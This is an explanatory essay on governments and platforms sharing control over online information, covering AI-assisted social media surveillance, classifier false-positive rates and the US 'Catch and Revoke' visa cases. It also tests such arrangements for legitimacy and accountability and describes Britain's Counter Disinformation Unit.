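# Government use of AI and shared state and platform control over information: legitimacy and accountability

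## What it means for states and platforms to share control over information

Most public argument and a great deal of private conversation now take place on services that private companies own. A government that wants to know what people are saying, or to remove some of it, usually needs help from one of those companies. The companies in turn depend on governments for access to markets and protection from lawsuits. Together, governments and companies decide much of what people can read and say online. AI has made this joint work cheaper and faster, and the public cannot see much of it.

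A platform here is any company's service that carries or generates information for many users, such as a social network, app store, messaging service or chatbot. An arrangement is any standing practice by which a public authority and a platform together affect what people see, what disappears and what is recorded.

On 27 October 2026, the European Commission proposed that Frontex, the European Union's border agency, run a centre to monitor public social media posts about migration. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU plans to let Frontex monitor social media and flag posts* that Frontex would also apply to become a trusted flagger, which means platforms would give priority to the content it reports, and that it could ask national authorities to issue removal orders. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, accepted that removing adverts for people smuggling is legitimate but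 objected to the wider mandate, which he described as "placing online speech under a border agency's watch". The new plan is not yet law, and criticism on privacy grounds ended a 2019 tender for similar monitoring.

### Six levers, and what AI does to each

The Frontex plan combines several powers that different offices usually hold. Officials can read what a platform's users post, send the platform referrals, pressure it informally or issue removal orders. They can also set conditions as a customer, or make the platform search for forbidden material itself. AI reduces the cost of examining one more item to almost nothing, which allows greater scale and speed. It also lets whoever runs it infer things about people that they never chose to post. It cannot give officials legal authority or settle what a rule should forbid.

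Reading public posts requires little or no help from the platform. *ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the *Christian Science Monitor* and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, saw documents in which US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) planned to watch "all social media activities" in real time. Contractors would supply daily summaries of "negative references to ICE". The stated purpose is to find threats that could disrupt the agency's lawful work, but negative references include much more than threats. *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users* (Maxwell, 2026) adds that the contractors' profiles can include people's locations and deleted messages, and *UC Berkeley uncovers ICE's plans to surveil social media in real time* (MATR, 2026) mentions psychological profiles.

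None of this strictly needs AI, but summarising a dozen networks every day would probably be impractical without it. *Stop the Chill* (2026), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes US agencies' growing use of AI to monitor the accounts of protesters, students and journalists. AI also reduces the labour needed for covert work. Police in Memphis once used a fake Facebook profile to befriend Black Lives Matter activists, which took an officer's time. Just Security's *Advances in AI Increase Risks of Government Social Media Monitoring*, an article from the Biden years, warned that generative AI could create convincing accounts and carry on their conversations without human help.

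Monitoring social media may not give governments much useful information. In 2021, lawyers at the US Department of Homeland Security reviewed the work of agents who collected social media posts to spot emerging threats. According to Just Security, they found that it had yielded "information of limited value". Today's AI models are far better at reading posts, but that only helps if the posts contain information about threats in the first place.

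A referral is a message in which an official reports content to a platform and asks for review, without legal compulsion. The platform then decides under its own content moderation rules whether to remove, restrict, label or rank down the post. The agency may use a classifier, an AI system that sorts items into categories such as "threat" and "no threat", to pick which posts to refer, and the platform may use another to decide what to do with them, so possibly nobody reads them carefully. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in March 2026 that it was rolling out more advanced AI for moderation. WorldbyStorm (2026), in *AI social media content moderation. What could possibly go wrong?*, quotes a *Guardian* report in which Meta employees say that replacing human moderators is causing mistakes. An automated referral is still a request, but how free the platform is to refuse depends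 on what else the official could do to it.

Officials can pressure a platform informally, using threats or influence without a legal order. US lawyers call this jawboning. AI takes away one of the platform's excuses for refusing. *Free Speech Is a Triangle* (2018), by the American legal scholar Jack Balkin, argues that as companies get better at watching and filtering their users, they become less able to claim that a government's demand is technically impossible, and they become more attractive targets. Governments can also use their influence to limit removals. In August 2026, India's government asked Meta to keep human reviewers involved because keyword-based AI takedowns can remove legitimate posts, as Business Standard's *Need a human touch* (2026) reports.

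A removal order is an official demand to take content down, backed by a legal penalty or the loss of a legal protection. AI mostly helps platforms comply. It can find copies of a post within minutes and meet deadlines that a human team would miss. But whether the post is illegal depends on the statute and often on facts outside the text, such as whether an accusation is true, and a tight deadline leaves little time to check them.

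Detection duties depend on AI more than any other lever does, because they require a platform to look for forbidden material before anyone has reported it. Software can find material that investigators already know by comparing a file's digital fingerprint with a list, a technique called hash matching. To find new material, the platform needs a classifier, which can only estimate whether something is forbidden, so the two methods differ considerably in the errors they produce.

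Last, a government can attach conditions to its money. *The Invisible Handshake* (Birnhack and Elkin-Koren, 2003) gives an early American example that did not involve platforms. The Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on sending indecent material to minors online, but it upheld a law that tied some library funding to the installation of filters. The government could therefore achieve through funding part of what it could not achieve through a ban. Conditions on AI contracts may also affect people who have no dealings with the government. This happens if a supplier changes how its chatbot answers to win a government customer and runs the same version for everybody.

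### When most of the flags are wrong

The number of mistakes a classifier makes depends on how rare its target is, as well as on the quality of the software. Suppose an agency runs a tool over 1,500,000 accounts, of which 0.1%, or 1,500, are real targets. This share of real targets among all the items examined is called the base rate. The tool catches 90% of the real targets and wrongly flags 1% of the other accounts. These figures are invented for illustration and are not measured error rates, such as those for message scanning in the European Union.

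| | Real targets | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 14,985 | 16,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 1,483,515 | 1,483,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 1,498,500 | 1,500,000 |

Of 16,335 flags, 1,350 are correct, which is about 8%. The remaining 14,985 are false positives, items that a classifier flags although they do not belong to the category sought. Yet the tool gives the right answer for 99% of all accounts, and a vendor could truthfully advertise it that way. (A tool that never flagged anyone would score 99.9%.)

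In general, let p be the base rate, s the share of real targets that the tool catches, and f the share of all others that it wrongly flags. Then:

share of flags that are right = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

When p is small, the share of flags that are correct depends mostly on f. In the example, a tool that caught every target would raise that share only from 8% to 9%. To make half the flags correct, the agency would have to cut f from 1% to about 0.09%. It could also use the original tool on a population with more real targets. If one account in ten were a target, about 91% of the flags would be correct. The same software may therefore be defensible for sorting accounts that investigators already have grounds to suspect, but not for scanning everyone's.

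The usual answer is that a person checks each flag. How well this works depends on whether the person's mistakes are independent of the tool's. A reviewer with the same error rates as the tool, but unrelated errors, would confirm 1,215 real targets and about 150 other people, so 89% of the confirmed flags would be right. Real reviewers are likely to repeat some of the tool's mistakes, because they look at the same ambiguous posts that the software misclassified and know that it flagged them. They are also short of time. Checking all 16,335 flags at five minutes each would take about 1,360 hours.

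Continuous monitoring wrongly flags more accounts, because every run can produce new errors. If the tool ran once a month and its mistakes were independent from month to month, about 11% of the innocent accounts, roughly 170,000, would be flagged at least once within a year. In practice, fewer accounts would be flagged, because the mistakes would tend to fall repeatedly on the same people, such as those who write in a language that the tool handles badly. A 2026 article on automated moderation by the digital-rights group EFF cites research that found persistent inequities in moderation for four languages with little training data.

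Published figures can easily mislead on this point. According to EFF, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told US senators in 2018 that of the ISIS and Al Qaida content Facebook removed, AI had flagged 99% before any person saw it. Because this is a share of removals, it does not show what share of the flags were correct, or how much lawful material, such as evidence of war crimes, was also removed.

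Better models help. Just Security criticised keyword tools that could mistake talk about a video game for a threat, an error a current language model would seldom make. But the formula works only if there is a fact about who belongs in the category. There is one when a fingerprint is checked against a known image, but not when someone is labelled "extremist". Police in Boston applied that label to online speech about Muslim religious and cultural practices, with no evidence of violence or terrorism. A more capable classifier given their category would have reproduced their judgement more faithfully.

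### The invisible handshake and new-school speech regulation

Birnhack and Elkin-Koren gave the name "invisible handshake" to cooperation between the state and private companies that is beyond the reach of judicial review. The clearest example, in their view, came from a cybercrime conference in the early 2000s, where eBay's director of law enforcement relations offered investigators customer information on request, without a subpoena. eBay owned PayPal, so it held financial records as well as addresses and bidding histories.

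Birnhack and Elkin-Koren argue that the state remained involved in the internet throughout, though many writers of the 1990s had expected the internet to weaken it. The state privatised the network and wrote market rules that helped a few firms become gatekeepers. Then, especially after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it recruited those firms because suspects are scattered and may be abroad, whereas service providers are few, have known addresses, keep records of their users' activity and carry the traffic. Service providers also face less scrutiny than officials do. The state can compel them by warrant or statute, or it can offer incentives and, if necessary, immunity from lawsuits.

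Birnhack and Elkin-Koren's argument about remedies has aged best. US constitutional law is framed around two parties, the state and the citizen, and the handshake adds a third, the company. A citizen can challenge a government that spies directly on her, and a company can challenge an order it dislikes. But if the company cooperates voluntarily, the citizen has no order or statute to attack, and the constitution does not ordinarily bind private firms. Her contract may not address the point, or the law may have made the company immune. Courts sometimes treat a private firm as an arm of the state, but Birnhack and Elkin-Koren thought it unclear whether that doctrine would cover voluntary help. They also said they were describing only one segment of the online world. Some cooperation has a clear legal basis. *Governance by Proxy* (Elkin-Koren and Haber, 2016) describes a legal framework that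 legislatures built so that agencies could lawfully obtain information from intermediaries.

Balkin reached a similar view by studying free speech. His *Old-School/New-School Speech Regulation* (2014) describes criminal penalties, damages and injunctions against speakers and publishers as "old-school" regulation. New-school regulation targets the infrastructure that speakers depend on, including search engines, payment systems and advertisers. It commonly works through collateral censorship, in which the state threatens one party to silence another. *Free Speech Is a Triangle* explains why this leads to excessive removal. A newspaper has an interest in defending its own reporter's story, but a platform has hardly any interest in defending a stranger's post, since losing one user costs it little and repeated liability could cost it a lot. Balkin likens the result to the licensing of printing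 presses in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, because a post stays down, without any court ruling, until someone inside the company or an algorithm allows it back.

The aim of the new school is familiar. *HLR Free Speech Symposium* (2014), a set of notes on a talk Balkin gave the same year, mentions older American attacks on the means of speaking, including bans on handbills and an attempt to deny a union federation any public place to meet. But a handful of private firms now own the meeting places and have the technical means to watch everyone in them.

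Balkin stresses that platforms also moderate for commercial reasons, because users avoid places where they feel unsafe and advertisers pay for users' attention. A removal is therefore not always the result of state pressure, and outsiders can't easily tell when it is. The user sees the same message whether the company applied its own policy or acted on an official's phone call.

### Legitimacy, accountability and four questions

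Legitimacy is the quality that gives those who exercise power the right to do so, as distinct from the ability. A ministry may be able to intimidate a platform, and a platform can certainly delete a post, but being able to do these things does not give either one the right to do them.

Accountability is narrower. The usual definition comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens. It treats accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These need not be penalties, since an ombudsman with no power to punish can still obtain redress, and they need not actually follow. But Bovens argues that without the possibility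 of consequences, the actor is only providing information.

Some scholars would drop that last condition and count reporting and debate as enough. The stricter version seems better for shared control, because a company can publish a great deal that nobody is in a position to act on. Bovens makes the related point that transparency is necessary for accountability but not sufficient. Shared control also complicates his definition, which refers to a single actor. When there are two, each can refer the questioner to the other, with the agency saying it only made a suggestion and the platform saying it only followed expert advice.

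Publicity is the requirement that people know the rules by which others exercise power over them. It is compatible with some secrecy about particular investigations, though how much is disputed. Freedom-of-information laws are one attempt to secure publicity, but they are poorly suited to shared control. Ken-Dror Feldman and Elkin-Koren (2020), in *Transparency in the Digital Environment*, note that Israel's law assumes transparency can restrain government, while the state now carries out many of its tasks through privately owned servers and data. There are similar gaps in the United States. After 2001 the FBI could demand records from libraries, the law forbade disclosure of the demands, and no official statistics existed, so Birnhack and Elkin-Koren had to rely on surveys of librarians. In one survey, 85 of 1,020 public libraries reported that the FBI had approached them.

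These definitions yield four questions to ask of any arrangement: whether it has a source of authority, whether it is public, whether the reason for it is good enough, and whether the people affected can hold those responsible to account. The first and third follow from the definition of a right to act, which needs both a source and a good enough reason. An arrangement can do well on one question and badly on another. For example, a published statute may authorise something disproportionate, and a secret practice may serve an excellent aim.

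1. Is there legal authority? The authority has to cover the particular lever. Permission to read public posts does not include permission to have them removed. Requests and informal pressure are attractive to officials partly because they seem to need no authority at all.

2. Are the rules public? Users should be able to find out what officials may ask for and what standard the platform applies in reply. If an AI system does the sorting, the category it looks for is in effect one of the rules.

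3. Is the aim justified, and are the means proportionate? Removing smugglers' adverts and watching all talk of migration may serve the same aim at very different cost. The cost includes the false positives, and it depends on what a flag leads to: 14,985 mistaken flags are a nuisance if each ends in a second look and a scandal if each ends in a detention. It also includes the chilling effect, people's avoidance of lawful speech for fear of the consequences. A US presidential commission wrote in 1967, in a passage that Birnhack and Elkin-Koren quote, that the mere suspicion of monitoring can inhibit people from voicing critical ideas, even if nobody is listening.

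4. Can affected people contest the decision? They first need notice, which means telling an affected person what action someone took, who took it and why. Then they need a body that can reverse the decision. An appeal to the platform may not be enough, because the platform will ask whether the post broke its rules, and the user's real complaint may be that an official had no business reporting it.

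## United States: AI review of visa holders' social media posts

The State Department issues visas to foreigners who come to the United States to study, work or visit, and it can revoke those visas. The Department of Homeland Security arrests and deports people through ICE. Through US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), it also decides who gets a work permit, citizenship or a green card, which lets the holder stay permanently. In March 2025 the two departments began to act together against students and scholars who had protested over the war in Gaza or criticised Israel. They relied heavily on what these people had published and what others had posted about them. The State Department called its initiative "Catch and Revoke".

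Most of the detail comes from two lawsuits. In *AAUP v. Rubio*, the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association (MESA) challenged the arrests. Young (2025), the federal judge who heard the case, based his account in *Findings of Fact and Rulings of Law* on a nine-day trial with 15 witnesses and 250 exhibits. His findings are the strongest evidence available. The officials' trial testimony is weaker because they were defending their own conduct, though they testified under oath and the plaintiffs' lawyers could challenge what they said. In *UAW v. State Department*, United Auto Workers and two other unions challenge the monitoring itself. United Auto Workers' *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in May, is the weakest of these sources because it gives one side's allegations before any trial. Many of its allegations cite contract records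 and official announcements, and the ones that do are stronger than the rest.

### From a cable to an arrest

President Trump set the aims in two executive orders of January 2025. One required officials to ensure that foreigners in the country "do not bear hostile attitudes" toward its culture, government or founding principles. The other required them to use all available legal tools against antisemitic harassment and violence. On 28 February Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, sent the "Catch and Revoke" cable to more than 200 diplomatic posts. It instructed consular officers to keep monitoring visa holders, inside or outside the United States, through law-enforcement systems, and generally to revoke the visa of anyone they caught misusing it. John Armstrong, the State Department's senior consular official, testified that the cable created no new legal power and only made officers more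 vigilant in using an existing one.

A second cable, in May, reported 150% more visa revocations between 1 March and 15 April than in the same weeks of 2024. Speech may not explain most of that rise, since Rubio said in April that most cancelled student visas had to do with offences such as drunk driving.

Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), an arm of ICE that normally pursues transnational crime, carried out the search for protesters. Peter Hatch had run its Office of Intelligence since 2019, and nobody had asked him to review protest activity before 2025. In early March of that year, someone in the department's leadership (he could not recall who) told him to go through the names on Canary Mission, a private website he had never heard of. It has entries on more than 5,000 people and groups who, according to its operators, promote hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews.

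Young found that most of the names came from this site. Others came from Betar US. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Student Deportation Policy Ruled Unconstitutional* describes both Betar US and Canary Mission as pro-Israel groups. HSI's top leaders passed down more lists, some apparently from the office of Tom Homan, the president's "border czar". Private campaigners therefore did most of the initial selection, and they had no duty to give the people they listed notice or a hearing.

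HSI pulled analysts off counterterrorism, counterintelligence, cyber and trade work to form a "Tiger Team". They searched government records and publicly available sources, and wrote what HSI calls reports of analysis on fewer than 5% of the roughly 5,000 people on the list. The office would normally have written a report on everyone it reviewed, but the list was so long that Hatch's team wrote them only on people who had taken part in protests.

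In 2024 Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish graduate student at Tufts University, co-wrote an article in the student newspaper that urged Tufts to divest from companies with ties to Israel. An HSI analyst completed a report on her on 17 March 2025 and attached the article and her Canary Mission entry. On 21 March Andre Watson, who headed HSI's National Security Division, referred her to the State Department by letter. Stuart Wilson, a deputy assistant secretary there, noted the same day that Homeland Security had supplied no evidence that she had engaged in antisemitic activity or publicly supported a terrorist organisation, and that its information did not establish any ground for finding her ineligible for a visa. He nevertheless recommended a "silent" revocation, which the law left to the department's discretion, and Armstrong approved it that day.

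Homeland Security then issued an administrative warrant, which immigration officials approve themselves without a judge. On 25 March plain-clothes agents handcuffed Öztürk on a street in Somerville, Massachusetts, putting on masks as they did so. They drove her out of the state and flew her to a detention centre in Louisiana the next day. She could not speak to a lawyer for almost 24 hours.

Green-card holders have no visa to revoke, so Rubio used a 1990 law against them. It allows the secretary of state to declare a foreigner deportable if there is reasonable ground to believe that the person's presence could have serious adverse consequences for foreign policy. The government could identify only four uses of this power before 2025, all in the 1990s and none concerning speech inside the country. Mahmoud Khalil, who had negotiated for protesters at Columbia University, was among the first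 people Rubio used it against. HSI issued its report on him on 6 March, and agents arrested him on the evening of 8 March.

Congress barred the secretary from using this power because of beliefs, statements or associations that would be lawful in the United States, unless he personally determines that a compelling foreign-policy interest is at stake. The power to revoke visas has no such restriction. Watson's letter on Öztürk left both options open, and Wilson chose revocation.

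Officials at every stage could point to somebody else's judgement. Hatch testified that his analysts looked for "indicators" and did not decide whether anything supported terrorism. Watson signed referral letters that he had not written. Armstrong relied solely on those letters and the analysts' reports when he recommended action against Khalil. In the case of Badar Khan Suri, a researcher at Georgetown University, Rubio stated in a memorandum that the department deferred to Homeland Security's assessment. That assessment rested partly on an analyst's remark that Khan Suri's Instagram posts appeared to be pro-Palestinian.

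None of these officials had a settled rule to apply. Hatch's analysts received no definition of "supporting terrorist organizations". Armstrong had never received guidance on what counts as antisemitism, although his own department publishes a definition that excludes criticism of Israel similar to that levelled at other countries. Troy Edgar, the deputy secretary of homeland security, was asked in a radio interview whether protesting was a deportable offence. He replied that he was focused on the visa process, although the interview was about Khalil, who had a green card.

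### What AI did and what analysts did

No AI tool appears in Young's account of how officials built these cases. Most of the names came from a website, analysts gathered the material, and a handful of officials passed memoranda to one another. But on 6 March 2025, in the programme's first week, the news site Axios cited senior State Department officials in reporting that it included "AI-assisted reviews" of tens of thousands of student visa holders' accounts. The United Auto Workers rely on that report. On 28 March, Rubio told journalists that he would not discuss how officials identified people, because they were looking for more people.

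Both accounts could be true. The State Department may have run its own AI review alongside HSI's manual one, or the AI review may have produced few of the cases that became public. Either way, nobody has shown that software picked out Öztürk, Khalil or any of the others whose files came up at the trial.

Purchasing records give better evidence of what the agencies can do. The United Auto Workers list eight commercial products. The buyers include two other parts of Homeland Security, Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA).

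| Product | Recorded buyers and contracts | What it does, according to sellers or agencies |
|---|---|---|
| SocialNet (ShadowDragon) | State Department, $48,500 (2025); ICE, $90,354 (2025) | Searches and analyses data from more than 100 social networks |
| ONYX (Fivecast) | ICE, $4.2 million (2023); TSA, $1.3 million (2024); CBP, $215,541 (2025) | Collects posts continuously, tracks changes in a person's "sentiment and emotion", and assesses risk from keywords, logos and images |
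| Babel X (Babel Street) | State Department, from 2021; Homeland Security, since at least 2017 | Searches social media, message boards and the dark web, and keeps looking for new material about a person |
| Skopenow | State Department, $513,251 (2021); ICE, $19,500 (ended July 2025) | Compiles a report on one person, isolating posts by keyword and identifying behaviour in images |
| Dataminr | State Department, $2.8 million (2025); Homeland Security, $656,249 (2025) | Follows news and social media, and searches for people, places and things across platforms |
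| Tangles (Penlink, which bought its maker Cobwebs) | ICE, $3.3 million (2023) and $2.3 million (2025) | Tries to identify faces, analyses the sentiment of posts and puts accounts on a watch list |
| NexusXplore | Homeland Security, $194,757 (2025) | Analyses large amounts of social media data for security risks |
| Zignal Labs | ICE, five-year licence | Analyses over 8 billion posts a day and supplies selected feeds |

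These records show that the agencies paid for the products, but not what anyone typed into them. Several contracts are older than the programme, so the agencies cannot have bought those tools for it, and most of the product descriptions come from vendors. The unions allege only that the government uses "these or other similar" technologies.

Even so, wider use of AI is likely, because an agency cannot monitor millions of visa holders unless software does most of the reading. Hatch said he needed the Tiger Team because a small group of analysts would have taken six months to get through 5,000 names. By April 2025, a Homeland Security task force was searching the accounts of the 1.5 million foreign students in the country, according to an NBC News report that the unions cite. At the pace Hatch described, the same small group would need 150 years to review those students and 5,500 years to review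 all 55 million visa holders.

The unions argue that AI tools struggle with nuance and context, so they flag too much lawful speech. A search for people who help terrorists would also face the base-rate problem, but officials used a much broader category. According to the United Auto Workers, Armstrong testified that support for terrorism could include calling Israel an "apartheid state" or urging limits on American military aid to it. Both are common opinions, and as with the Boston police's "extremist" label, a more accurate tool would only find more people who had said things the constitution protects.

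A platform's objection may not stop this kind of collection. The unions cite a September 2025 *Forbes* report that ICE had spent millions on surveillance technology Facebook had banned.

### From campus protesters to every visa holder

On the day of Öztürk's arrest, Rubio sent another cable, which made social media checks mandatory for three groups of applicants for student and exchange visas. One group was anyone who had been in the United States on such a visa between 7 October 2023, the day Hamas attacked Israel, and 31 August 2024. This would include students who had never mentioned the war.

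The United Auto Workers' complaint documents the later steps with cables and announcements, so this part is better supported than its claims about how officials use the tools. At the end of May 2025 the State Department began screening everyone who applied for a visa to visit Harvard University, including guest speakers. In June it extended full screening to all student and exchange applicants. In August it said that all 55 million visa holders were subject to "continuous vetting". In December it extended full screening to skilled workers on H-1B visas and their families. Existing visa holders face the same checks if they travel abroad and need a new visa to return.

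In April 2025, USCIS also began to count antisemitic activity on social media against applicants for green cards and other immigration benefits. In August it added "anti-American" views. Guidance from March 2026 gives officers examples of posts that should weigh heavily against a green card, including a map with Israel's name crossed out and replaced by "Palestine", and the sentence "Stop Israeli Terror in Palestine".

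The range of topics also grew. In October 2025 the State Department revoked the visas of six people over comments about the murder of Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist, and published some of the comments. Three days later it posted that Bluesky, a social network popular with liberals, was "a great place to research visa revocations".

Since June 2025, applicants for student and exchange visas have had to set all their social media profiles to "public", and H-1B applicants have had to do the same since December. In the Harvard cable, Rubio had already told officers to consider whether a private account, or no online presence, was a sign of evasiveness. In February 2026, the White House budget office approved a USCIS plan to make applicants list every social media identifier they had used in the past five years. The plan also covers US citizens who sponsor certain applications, and USCIS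 expects about 3.5 million people a year to fill in the forms. Anyone covered by the plan who posts under a pseudonym to avoid attention would have to disclose it to the government.

USCIS warned in April 2025 that "EVERYONE should be on notice" and that its social media vetting "never stops", but it completed 12,502 individual checks for anti-American views in the whole 2025 fiscal year. That is about 0.4% of the number of people it expects to fill in the new forms each year. The agency may have sped up since then. Even if officials rarely carry out such a threat, it can still deter people from expressing such views.

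### Who stopped speaking

Several professors testified about what they had given up. Megan Hyska, a Canadian philosopher at Northwestern University, withheld a finished opinion article critical of the Trump administration. Nadje Al-Ali of Brown University cancelled trips abroad and dropped an article about Hamas and Israel. Bernhard Nickel, a German who teaches at Harvard, stopped protesting, writing and signing public letters, and he cancelled a visit to his terminally ill brother. All three have green cards. They testified under their own names because Young refused to let witnesses appear anonymously, so the most frightened members of the two associations probably never came to court.

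The government's lawyer suggested that the fear was self-imposed and quoted Kierkegaard to Nickel: "anxiety is the dizziness of freedom". Young instead found that the officials had intended to frighten people into silence and had succeeded, apparently beyond their original aims.

The best figures come from a United Auto Workers survey of its own members, who include about 120,000 workers in higher education. The other two unions also ran surveys. More than 1,000 auto-union members replied, and 770 of them already knew that the government was monitoring noncitizens' posts for the views they expressed. Of those 770, 471 (61%) had changed what they did on social media as a result. Among the 257 who identified themselves as noncitizens, 217 (84%) had done so, and 211 of them gave fear of being targeted themselves as a reason. Among all 770 members who knew of the monitoring, 384 had held back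 from posting at least once, 178 had removed posts and 122 had deleted accounts.

These percentages do not apply to foreign students in general, or even to the union's own noncitizen members. People chose whether to reply, and those who had changed their behaviour had more reason to. The union left out everyone who had not heard of the monitoring. It also described the monitoring as "viewpoint-driven" and wanted the results for a lawsuit.

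Comparing groups within the survey is more informative. Among declared noncitizens, 84% had changed their behaviour, compared with 254 (about 50%) of the other 513 respondents, most of whom were presumably citizens. The same union recruited both groups and asked them the same questions, so general enthusiasm for the lawsuit cannot easily explain the gap. More likely, people with more to lose were more careful. The 50% figure is also striking because the government cannot deport citizens. Many respondents, 275 in all, said they had held back for fear of drawing attention to international students they knew.

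AI's contribution to the fear is harder to determine. The unions allege, plausibly, that automated tools make the threat to watch everyone believable. But their survey asked about monitoring in general, and the professors described their reactions to particular arrests, especially the video of Öztürk's. A government without AI could have caused much of the same fear using one website, a few dozen analysts and a camera.

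### The government's defence and the courts' answers

Rubio's main argument was that nobody has a right to a visa. He said consular officers refuse applicants every day and may revoke a visa if they later learn facts that would have led them to refuse it. He denied that every opinion put a visa at risk, saying the department would not revoke one because a student complained about paper straws. His argument is largely right about the State Department's power at the border, but it is less convincing about people who already live in the country, for whom revocation can mean arrest, months of legal proceedings and deportation. Young held that foreigners lawfully in the country have the same freedom of speech as citizens, with the same limits.

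Officials also said they were punishing conduct. Some campus protesters had occupied buildings, and Yunseo Chung, a green-card holder whom Rubio declared deportable along with Khalil, faced charges of trespass and obstruction. HSI reported no criminal history for Khalil, Khan Suri or Öztürk. Armstrong wrote "actions, not words" in his notes on Öztürk and testified that protest and association "are not speech". The judge believed this was his honest reason, but pointed out that American law protects expressive acts as well as words. He found no evidence that Öztürk had done anything except co-write the article, criticise Israel and belong to a group that endorsed the same criticism as a banned group.

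The security argument deserves more weight than the programme's critics usually give it. Armstrong told the court that vetting mistakes could lead to another attack like the Boston Marathon bombing or 11 September, and Young acknowledged the pressure on such officials. But the officials' own files did not support the argument in these cases. Armstrong warned Rubio that Homeland Security had no indication that Mohsen Mahdawi, a Columbia student with a green card, had given material support to terrorism. He added that a court might consider Mahdawi's actions "inextricably tied" to protected speech. Rubio declared Mahdawi deportable anyway, and agents arrested him at an appointment for his citizenship test.

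Analysts read only what anyone could read. This is a good answer to a complaint about privacy, at least where the user chose to make the account public, but not to a complaint about retaliation. Öztürk accepted that officials might read her article when she published it, but not that they might arrest her for it.

Young's central finding was that Rubio and Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, had set out to make examples of a few noncitizens who held pro-Palestinian views in order to silence the rest. He agreed with the government that there was no policy of deporting everyone who held such views, but he thought the targeting he found was worse. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which represented the plaintiffs, describes the ruling as one against a policy of arresting, detaining and deporting noncitizens who took part in pro-Palestinian protest. That description is compatible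 with Young's finding as long as "policy" means the targeting of those few.

On 22 January 2026 the judge declared the policy unconstitutional but declined to issue a broad injunction. Bloomberg Government's *Noem, Rubio Slammed for ‘Breathtaking’ Free Speech Plot* reports that he instead announced special protection for noncitizens who had belonged to the AAUP or MESA when the associations sued. If the government changes such a member's immigration status, the court will presume retaliation unless officials can show an appropriate reason. A foreign student who had joined neither association gets no such presumption. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Court Restricts Trump Administration’s Ability to Deport Noncitizens for Pro-Palestinian Advocacy*, MESA's president, Ussama Makdisi, welcomed the ruling but said the chilling effect still had to be redressed.

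Individual challenges have had mixed results. In February 2026, lawyers for Öztürk and Mahdawi told an appeals court that immigration judges had ended both deportation cases because Homeland Security had not proved its grounds. Khan Suri won release on bail, and a federal appeals court noted that the government did not contest a finding that it had detained him in retaliation for his speech. Khalil won an injunction, but in January 2026 another appeals court dismissed his petition as premature. Momodou Taal, a doctoral student at Cornell University, asked a court for protection and then left the country. All of them could challenge the government's actions only after it had detained them or tried to.

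The trial forced officials to explain themselves, which Rubio had refused to do in public. According to the AAUP's *Landmark Ruling Blocks Ideological Deportation Policy Targeting Pro-Palestine Scholars*, it compelled the disclosure of new information about the policy. Without the trial, Canary Mission's role and the doubts that Wilson and Armstrong put in writing might well have stayed secret.

*AAUP v. Rubio* concerned what officials did to people after reading about them. The unions want a court to stop the viewpoint-based monitoring itself and forbid any use of the material already collected. To sue, they need standing, which means showing an injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Most of their members have never heard from an immigration officer, so the unions rely on self-censorship and withdrawal from union and political activity as the injury. They point to deleted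 accounts, members who no longer attend rallies or want their names in meeting minutes, and supporters who did not vote in a union election because they feared being watched.

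## Britain and Israel: officials who report posts under a platform's own rules

Some officials in Britain and Israel act against online posts, whereas American immigration officials used posts against the people who wrote them. When the British and Israeli officials find a post they consider harmful, they check the platform's terms of service and tell the company that the post appears to break them. The company decides what to do. If it removes the post, the author may learn that it broke the company's rules, but not that an official reported it.

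A platform's terms usually forbid much more than the law does. For example, a company may ban false claims about vaccines that are normally legal in Britain. Officials can cite those terms to get a company to remove a post they have no power to ban. Israeli officials say the posts they report also appear to be criminal, but they do not ask a court to decide that before reporting them.

### From an election team to a permanent unit

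The British government's account comes from Storey (2024), a witness statement to the public inquiry into the Covid-19 pandemic. Susannah Storey was the senior civil servant responsible for the Counter Disinformation Unit, and she drew partly on colleagues' knowledge for the statement. She defines disinformation as falsehood that people spread to deceive, and misinformation as falsehood they spread by accident.

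The unit began in March 2019 as the Counter Disinformation Cell, a temporary group led by the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport and meant to operate only at times of heightened risk. Officials tried it out during that year's European elections and used it again for the general election in December. They revived it on 5 March 2020 for the pandemic, when up to 50 people from several departments worked on it, for a time seven days a week. The cell then became a permanent unit. It moved to the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in 2023 and was renamed the National Security Online Information Team (NSOIT) that October. Its remit during the pandemic included public health, but *Social Media* (Narayan, 2025), a minister's written answer to Parliament, lists only public safety and national security.

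During the pandemic, analysts or a contractor searched public posts by keyword. The analysts checked doubtful claims against sources such as health service guidance, the BBC and the fact-checking charity Full Fact. An analyst could recommend referring a post to the platform if it seemed false, potentially harmful and against the platform's terms. A more senior or experienced colleague reviewed every recommendation, and senior civil servants looked at borderline cases. The main platforms had agreed to treat the unit as a trusted flagger, a status for which EU law now sets conditions.

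Staff could not refer posts by elected politicians, journalists or established news outlets. This kept the unit out of some political arguments but did not protect ordinary people who made the same arguments. The unit did not begin to combine its written rules in a single compliance policy until autumn 2021, and it finished in March 2023, when most of its pandemic work was over. The policy, part of which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) has published, required analysts to report on themes rather than private individuals and to redact personal details where they could.

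One of Storey's examples is a good argument for referrals. In March 2022 the Russian embassy in London tweeted that reported casualties at a maternity hospital in Mariupol, Ukraine, were fake. Twitter, now X, had a rule against denying mass-casualty events and calling the victims actors. The unit reported the tweet under that rule and Twitter removed it. The tweet came from a government at war and plainly fell under the rule.

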